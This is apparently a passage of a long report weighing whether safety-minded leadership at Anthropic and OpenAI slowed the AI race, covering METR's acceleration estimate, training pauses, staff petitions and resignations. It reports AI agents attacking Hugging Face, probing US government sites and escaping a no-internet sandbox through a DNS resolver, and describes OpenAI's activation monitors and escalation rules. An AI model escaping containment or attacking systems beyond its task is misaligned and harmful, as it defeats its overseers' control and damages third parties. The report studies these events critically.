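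This order of events doesn't prove that one company copied another, because the companies faced the same incentives and METR's original design included an allowance for careless rivals. But if dates and resemblance are enough to credit Anthropic with the spread of frameworks, they are also enough to attribute the spread of the loopholes to it.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises, especially about pausing, without adopting anything like Anthropic's new Risk Reports. At least one later event is evidence against this prediction. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that in early September OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, because of a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. The delay came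 about six months after Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September 2026, and rivals responded the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, as Brewster (2026) reports in *'Dario is right'*. That headline quotes Elon Musk, who owns xAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span.

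People rarely change their minds that quickly. Musk had been warning about AI for years. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company had already delayed Astra. Amodei probably gave his rivals an occasion to say something they had been considering. That is useful in itself, because a company afraid to slow down alone needs to know whether others would join it. Agreeing also put rivals at little disadvantage, because Amodei was proposing limits that would apply to everyone. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the wider industry was split over a coordinated slowdown.

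Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is more likely to influence rivals, because Anthropic promised to go first and then did. Altman said he supported giving evaluators employee-like access. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar steps across the industry, but rivals still have to let the evaluators in.

Anthropic itself doubted that its example could get rivals to slow down. In June, according to Tom's Hardware, it said it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would just change who was leading. If that is right, the race to the top can spread filters, reports and tests, but not a slowdown, the one measure that Amodei now considers essential.

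### Before Anthropic existed

The argument that these people accelerated AI starts with their work at OpenAI. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later. Amodei led the work on both, and Tom Brown, another future founder of Anthropic, was the GPT-3 paper's first author.

Four of Anthropic's seven founders, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Brown and Amodei, were also among the authors of a January 2020 paper on scaling laws. It measured a model's loss, *L*, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and found that it fell steadily as the computing power used in training, *C*, increased:

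*L* ∝ *C*^−0.05

Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and a hundred times as much cuts it by about 21%. These seemingly small gains were predictable, and lower loss came with new abilities. A company could now estimate how much a larger model would reduce the loss before spending millions of dollars on it. By publishing the result, the researchers let competitors do the same.

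As OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark held back the full GPT-2 for about nine months because of worries about misuse. But OpenAI had described its methods well enough for outsiders to start building their own versions.

We can only guess how much sooner all this made AI arrive. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, in 2017, and had plenty of chips. Critics think the OpenAI group brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, whereas Karnofsky thinks others were close to noticing what large models could do. Google and DeepMind did train models larger than GPT-3 within two years of it, which supports Karnofsky's view. But by then they had a published method to follow, and Google was in no hurry to sell a chatbot until ChatGPT alarmed it in late 2022. The future founders of Anthropic probably saved their competitors significant time, though perhaps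 not several years.

### The Claude that stayed inside

The strongest evidence of restraint is Anthropic's decision to keep the first Claude, which it had trained in spring 2022, from the public until March 2023. Anthropic explained that by then the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude was still unreleased when OpenAI set off the AI boom by releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

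Anthropic may have given up the chance to own the industry's most famous product, although a company of its size might not have had enough chips to serve as many users as ChatGPT attracted. Even if releasing an early Claude would have started the same boom, keeping it private delayed the boom by only about six to eight months, until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both sides can cite this episode, because it shows that Anthropic's leaders gave up something valuable to avoid speeding up the race and that one company's restraint can delay the race only briefly.

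Anthropic's restraint was temporary. Several people came away from conversations with Amodei believing that the company wouldn't push the frontier, though what he told them is still disputed. Gwern spoke with him in October 2022. By April 2023, according to TechCrunch, Anthropic was telling potential investors that it wanted to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available, and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Even if the listeners had understood Amodei correctly, their understanding was out of date within six months.

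Anthropic now leads the field. Amodei writes of having sacrificed "substantial chunks of our commercial lead", which implies that the company has one. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. Revenue pays for the chips that train the next model, so a company growing this fast can speed up the whole industry's spending even if no other company changes pace.

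Suppose OpenAI starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 1 and grows tenfold (the starting figures are invented). Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Todd found that the actual combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, followed a similar pattern, growing 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Anthropic very likely created some of that growth, but not all of it, because some of its customers would have bought from OpenAI if Claude hadn't existed.

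### What METR measured

Anthropic's models also speed up the company's own work. *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as in earlier years, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Anthropic's staff surveys weren't much better evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey behind that conclusion was too small and its questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work.

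METR's assessment of 5 November used stronger evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

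Anthropic keeps an index, based on a public one from the research group Epoch AI, that combines each model's scores on many tests into one number. METR mainly compared how fast this number rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it has risen since. Unreleased models made a big difference to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump with Mythos.

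| Estimate | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A rate of about two means that Anthropic made as much progress on these tests in one year as in the previous two years. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up, although AI still couldn't make major contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

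There are good reasons for caution. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, stresses that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply well to messier work. METR's staff disagreed on some points. They also worked only from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The lower figure for all developers might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

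Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress would be a bigger change than it sounds. Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power and researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units and computing power still adds one, better methods must now add three.

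Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. She allows for a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because researchers have already made the easier discoveries. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a twelvefold gain roughly match this estimate but add little support for it, because METR's own criticism of such reports applies here.

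### What Anthropic told the public

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

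Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the old speed, so even the tiny difference between 1.97 and 2 matters. Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, but its staff weren't sure the company was below the threshold. A reader of the public report would have thought it was safely below. In a prospectus filed the same week as METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

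Anthropic didn't immediately comment on the findings when Chan and Huamani asked about them for *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The evidence it had removed from METR's assessment included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Its stated reason, that publication could speed up other developers, may well be sound, but it makes the company hard to judge. The best evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving might also help its rivals move faster, so the more seriously Anthropic takes the race, the less the public can learn about its part in it. Mowshowitz accepts that some of the removals were necessary to get a report at all, but thinks Congress should demand to see the full version.

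METR published its findings less than two months after Amodei called for a slowdown, but the contrast isn't strong evidence of hypocrisy. Most of the year that METR measured came before his essay, and Amodei had given the same acceleration as his first reason for writing it. Anthropic had also given METR access a month before the essay appeared. It is fairer to criticize his company for contributing heavily to the problem he described and for not having announced a slowdown of its own by the time METR finished.

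On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pretraining and a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to harm the business much.

### A field without Anthropic

None of this evidence establishes the net effect, because nobody can observe the AI industry without these people in it. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which shows how fast the company is moving but not how much slower the field would be without Anthropic. Carlsmith also warned that if Anthropic had never existed, its staff would still have worked somewhere, perhaps making OpenAI both faster and more careful.

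The two effects are also measured in different units, one in years lost and the other in the speed of safety work. Suppose that in 2021 the world had 12 years left before AI became dangerous, and that Anthropic cut this to 11. Safety work would have to go about 9% faster to make the same progress in the time left. If Anthropic cut it to 8 years, safety work would have to go 50% faster. These timelines are invented, and nobody has a reliable measure of the speed of safety work.

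Amodei has argued since 2017 that extra time is worth much more just before AI becomes very powerful than years earlier. If he is right, scaling GPT-3 early did limited harm, because it brought the difficult last years forward without making them shorter. Keeping the first Claude private did limited good for the same reason. Anthropic's current behaviour matters far more than either decision, and METR finds that the company is now moving at about twice its old speed.

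Comparing how much computing power Anthropic uses for safety and for capabilities would show whether the safety work that is supposed to justify its speed is keeping up. METR had planned to check this, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

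## How companies led by others, and researchers outside the top posts, compare

OpenAI is the obvious comparison for Anthropic because the two companies sell similar products to many of the same customers and deal with the same governments. But Sam Altman ran a start-up and then the start-up investor Y Combinator before OpenAI, and has never worked as an alignment researcher. If a leader's background matters a great deal, the two companies should respond differently to similar problems.

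A difference between OpenAI and Anthropic isn't necessarily due to a difference between Altman and Amodei, though. Anthropic's founders took several of the researchers most worried about safety with them when they left OpenAI, and Leike, Schulman and Kirchner moved to Anthropic in 2024, so OpenAI's record since then partly reflects who had left.

### OpenAI after its agents escaped

Until the summer of 2026 the comparison favoured Anthropic. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024. That October it broke up its AGI Readiness team, which studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, and in February 2026 it disbanded the small Mission Alignment team. OpenAI probably doesn't see such groups as central, since it closed three in under two years, though people who move to other teams may carry on with the same work.

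OpenAI's behaviour changed after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Stopped some training for two weeks | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Slowed the release of its Astra model | Test results, and a rule OpenAI had already written |
| By 18 August | Monitored far more of its training and testing | The attack and the test results |
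| 11 September | Ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026 | Altman's judgement, and possibly the markets |
| 25 September | Stopped training its most advanced models again | Another escape, on 20 September |
| By October | Backed AI bills in Illinois and California | Staff, politics and, by its own account, the models' progress |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first halt. The company stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It let each kind of work resume once engineers had made it safer. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August,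 while it used smaller runs to test how the model behaved. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a more awkward comparison for Anthropic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pause development if a model reached "critical" danger, and early tests suggested that Astra might have done so in cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier company had previously slowed one of its own models for this reason, and adds that Anthropic had rolled back its own promise to pause six months earlier. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026),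 Altman wrote that the whole field would need shared standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic had said in February that it could not commit to industry-wide steps unilaterally.

The company not led by an alignment researcher acted alone on a written promise, after the company led by one had dropped a similar promise. I find this hard to reconcile with any strong claim that former safety researchers make more careful chief executives.

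But the sacrifice was fairly small. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing the delay. On 28 August, ten days after describing its slower pace, the company started training a significantly more powerful model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. OpenAI also had much more to account for than Anthropic did. Its agents had attacked another company, and lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

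Nolan writes that Anthropic also took steps to pause training while it investigated incidents involving its own models, but doesn't say when or for how long. If so, both companies stopped some work when their models misbehaved, regardless of their leaders' backgrounds. By contrast, Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's six-week delay in November.

OpenAI's wider monitoring may be better evidence of its priorities than either halt, because the company has to keep paying for it. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. These check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of theft, destruction or attempts to get round safeguards. If a critical security violation looks likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within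 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered other runs in which models used tools, so the attack seems to have prompted a safeguard that the company could have introduced earlier.

Even after this, on 20 September, an agent that wasn't supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. It was working on a search task and did this through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI would resume only after it had confirmed the gap was closed and attacked its own system to look for others. Promising to meet these conditions is better than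 promising a pause of fixed length, although OpenAI itself decides when it has met them.

Pressure from the White House doesn't explain the second halt. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump, who thinks fears of AI are overblown, said around the same time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Members of Congress were pushing the other way, and OpenAI had just told several federal agencies about odd behaviour by its agents on their websites. The incidents seem enough to explain the halt, without any special virtue or vice in the company's leaders.

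### Why OpenAI stayed private

Altman's clearest personal decision was to delay taking OpenAI public. He told Fortune that going public would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety," and that OpenAI's mission sometimes called for choices that didn't clearly benefit its business or shareholders. Critics of Amodei wanted him to do something similar.

But OpenAI was already leaning towards delaying its flotation in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Ma (2026) notes in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that a main consideration then was the flotation of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and quickly tumbled. War with Iran was also unsettling the markets. Safety concerns may have settled the decision, or given Altman a better way to explain one he had nearly made. In either case he also had a commercial reason to delay, so the delay is weaker evidence of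 his priorities than the interview suggests.

### Pressure from staff

Executives can't easily replace their best researchers. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that competition for them has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Curi also reports that an OpenAI investor thinks chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers. If the investor is right, staff can impose some of the caution people hope to get from a safety-minded leader.

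The July petition was the largest public attempt, with 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported its launch in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and more than 1,300 by September. The petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warns that automated research could advance AI faster than anyone can understand or control it, and observes that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Because it asks only for the tools to pace AI, someone who thought now was the wrong time to slow down could still sign it to have the means to do so later.

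Company leaders signed as well as employees, including Amodei, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, John Schulman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Schulman added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Pachocki made his career in capabilities research, yet by September he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Karnofsky had defended racing partly by arguing that too many of Anthropic's rivals did not want to slow down. Pachocki's position is some evidence against that, at least for OpenAI, though a chief scientist doesn't set company policy alone.

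No government decision clearly traces to the petition. OpenAI used the petition's term "pacing" for its training halt three weeks later, and Amodei used the term in September. The attack on Hugging Face had become public in the meantime and gave OpenAI and Anthropic a stronger reason to act than the petition did.

Staff at OpenAI had a clearer success in opposing Greg Brockman's political donations. Leading the Future, a group that opposes many AI safety rules, had said that Brockman and his wife would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the first gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) follows the argument through internal messages. On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a blog post about the company's political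 position. In the published post, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it.

Ten days after the post, Brockman told colleagues he felt terrible that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and said he had no plans to give more. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that an opposing group, the Guardrails Alliance, credits his decision to pressure from inside and outside the company. Some OpenAI employees had promised the alliance more than $200,000 of their own money in July.

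Brockman's own words make this the best-documented case of researchers changing an executive's decision. But the second payment was already overdue before he wrote the message, so he may have been having doubts. The group also kept the first $25 million, along with $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑* relays a Reuters report that in October, shortly after Brockman signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on OpenAI's behalf, the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. By then Anthropic had given at least $40 million to the other side. The two companies' leaders chose differently on political spending, though not on training halts.

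Researchers also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI told Curi that the progress of its own technology drives its policy. Her other sources say executives were adapting to public opinion and, once they expected some regulation, tried to shape it. All these causes pushed OpenAI toward supporting regulation, so outsiders can't tell how much the researchers contributed.

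On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). Sinkewicz (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). All three had regularly posted about safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

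A company that works with dangerous models needs to enforce its confidentiality rules, and the allegation may be true. But the alleged recipient was a safety organisation, not a competitor, and two weeks earlier Altman had supported giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Under such an arrangement, the company and the evaluators would have agreed in advance on what staff could tell them. Worried researchers have to guess what they may share without one, and after these dismissals most will presumably be cautious.

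### Resignations and public agreement

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until he left in February 2026, the same month the company withdrew its promise to pause. In his farewell letter, he wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* connects this to the company's need for money and its work with the military, but that is the outlet's interpretation. In the passage it quotes, Sharma describes the same difficulty in himself and in society, and doesn't name a decision he opposed. His letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt the pressure, but it gave managers little to reverse, and no decision visibly changed.

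Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI from 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. In 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese summary of interviews in New York Magazine, he recalls a conversation about Anthropic's research plans for the coming year. Some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation. Coxon had assumed that society would take superintelligence seriously as it got close, and he decided that he didn't want to take part.

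He worked at both companies, and thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first". Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI and joined Anthropic in 2024, gives a similar comparison. He says OpenAI stressed the benefits of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic stressed the risks and needed to see its competitors as evil, and that both lines of thought led to building stronger models.

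If Coxon and Wu are right, a leader from alignment research changes what the staff believe about the danger more than what the company does about it. Each of them left both companies, so they aren't typical employees, but because they dislike both equally, they have less reason to flatter either.

Two researchers who stayed at Anthropic agreed with much of what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, gave an estimate of the risk and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

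Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That counts against the simple story that power and money make people complacent. It doesn't count much against the kind of drift described earlier, in which people remain frightened but come to think that what frightens them is necessary. Senior staff may also worry more because they joined earlier, when few people went to Anthropic for any other reason.

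Five days after Coxon's post, Amodei called for a slowdown and promised to admit outside evaluators. The resignation may have affected the timing or the tone, but Anthropic had begun admitting outsiders before Coxon left, since METR had been working inside the company since August. His clearest effect was on colleagues, who said in public what they had presumably been saying at work.

David Robinson's case shows what someone below the top can achieve before leaving. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he led work on the Preparedness Framework and was responsible for the safety reports on twelve frontier releases. He resigned in October and wrote in The Atlantic that his colleagues went from one launch to the next with hardly any time to consider fundamental changes. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where one person's mistake can't lead to disaster.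 But the framework he and other staff had written in advance required OpenAI to act when Astra reached its threshold, and that slowed the model more than any resignation has.

### Careers outside the companies

Paul Christiano may have influenced AI companies more from outside than he could have as a researcher inside one. After leaving OpenAI for nonprofit research, he estimated about a 50% chance of doom soon after human-level AI. His work with METR shaped Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, which led the company to build its filters against biological weapons.

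As an adviser, however, Christiano could help design Anthropic's promise to pause but couldn't stop the company from withdrawing it. In April 2024 he became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and his post gave him no law to enforce. The next administration renamed the institute and shifted its focus to standards and competitiveness.

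Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, chose public advocacy. He found the company's leaders very good at listening to everyone, agreeing and then doing nothing. He calls the plan to gather power now and do good with it later "moral debt". A company can always put off doing that good, because there is always a competitor still in the race.

His refusal to promise not to criticise OpenAI helped change the company's policy. In May 2024 the press reported that people who left without signing such a promise risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from the promise, and he kept his shares. Later resignations have been more informative because people who leave can now explain why without risking their shares.

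His later advocacy has reached more people, but its results are less definite. In 2025 his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which automated research leads to catastrophe within a few years. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, but the administration continued to oppose most regulation. Miles Brundage, who did policy research at OpenAI until 2024, founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies. He doesn't think companies should assess themselves, but they will accept stricter outside audits only if they choose to or a law requires it.

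### A company with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever tried to keep the authority of a chief executive while avoiding pressure from customers. His company, Safe Superintelligence, raised $1 billion in September 2024, three months after its founding, and another $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. As planned, it had released nothing by the end of 2025.

Sutskever argued in his November 2025 interview that the money went further than it appeared to, because larger companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and many of their researchers to improve products. In his view, this makes the gap in resources left for research smaller than the gap in funding. That may be true, but Anthropic raised about 47 times as much before it went public. If useful alignment research requires the most capable models, as Amodei believes, a company without revenue will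 struggle to do it for long.

The model postpones commercial pressure instead of removing it. Investors who bought in at a $32 billion valuation expect a very large return, which depends on one result because the company will have no sales before then. The company also has to keep its staff while rivals offer them very large sums. In 2025 Meta tried to buy the company. Sutskever refused, but his co-founder Daniel Gross, then the chief executive, left to join Meta, and Sutskever replaced him.

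Refusing Meta is the clearest decision that Safe Superintelligence's structure made possible, because its founder had no products to support and enough money for years. Its influence on decisions at other companies is harder to find. Because it publishes little and sells nothing, rivals' customers and recruits see few practices they could ask those rivals to match, so it can't take part in a race to the top. Sutskever's shift towards gradual release suggests that he also came to see a drawback in showing the public nothing.

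### Who is left after the departures

When researchers resign over safety, a smaller share of those who remain would object to a risky release. Suppose 40 of a hypothetical company's 100 researchers would object. Each year a quarter of the remaining objectors and a tenth of the other researchers leave, and nobody replaces them. After three years about 17 objectors and 44 others remain, so the share who would object has fallen from 40% to 28%. From outside, the company would seem to have become more relaxed about safety, even though nobody had changed their mind.

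Alexander argues that people inside AI companies, people who have left and people who never joined are about equally worried. Hubinger and Marks fit that view. If he is right, departures probably remove mainly people who have stopped believing that staying helps, rather than those who think the danger is greatest, and leave a group that broadly accepts the case for building. Its members can still argue openly about the risks, as Anthropic's do by most accounts, while fewer and fewer of them question whether the company should be competing to build AI.

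Staying also has attractions unrelated to this reasoning. Coxon said that watching the next model train makes people feel less powerless, as though being close to events gave them some control. Kokotajlo remembers a researcher telling him that he was now nobody and asking who would protect him. Someone who leaves loses money, colleagues, computing power and early knowledge of what is coming.

Departures may also weaken a formal check on Anthropic's leaders. If employees ever had to vote to save the Long-Term Benefit Trust, those most willing to do so would be among the most likely to have already resigned.
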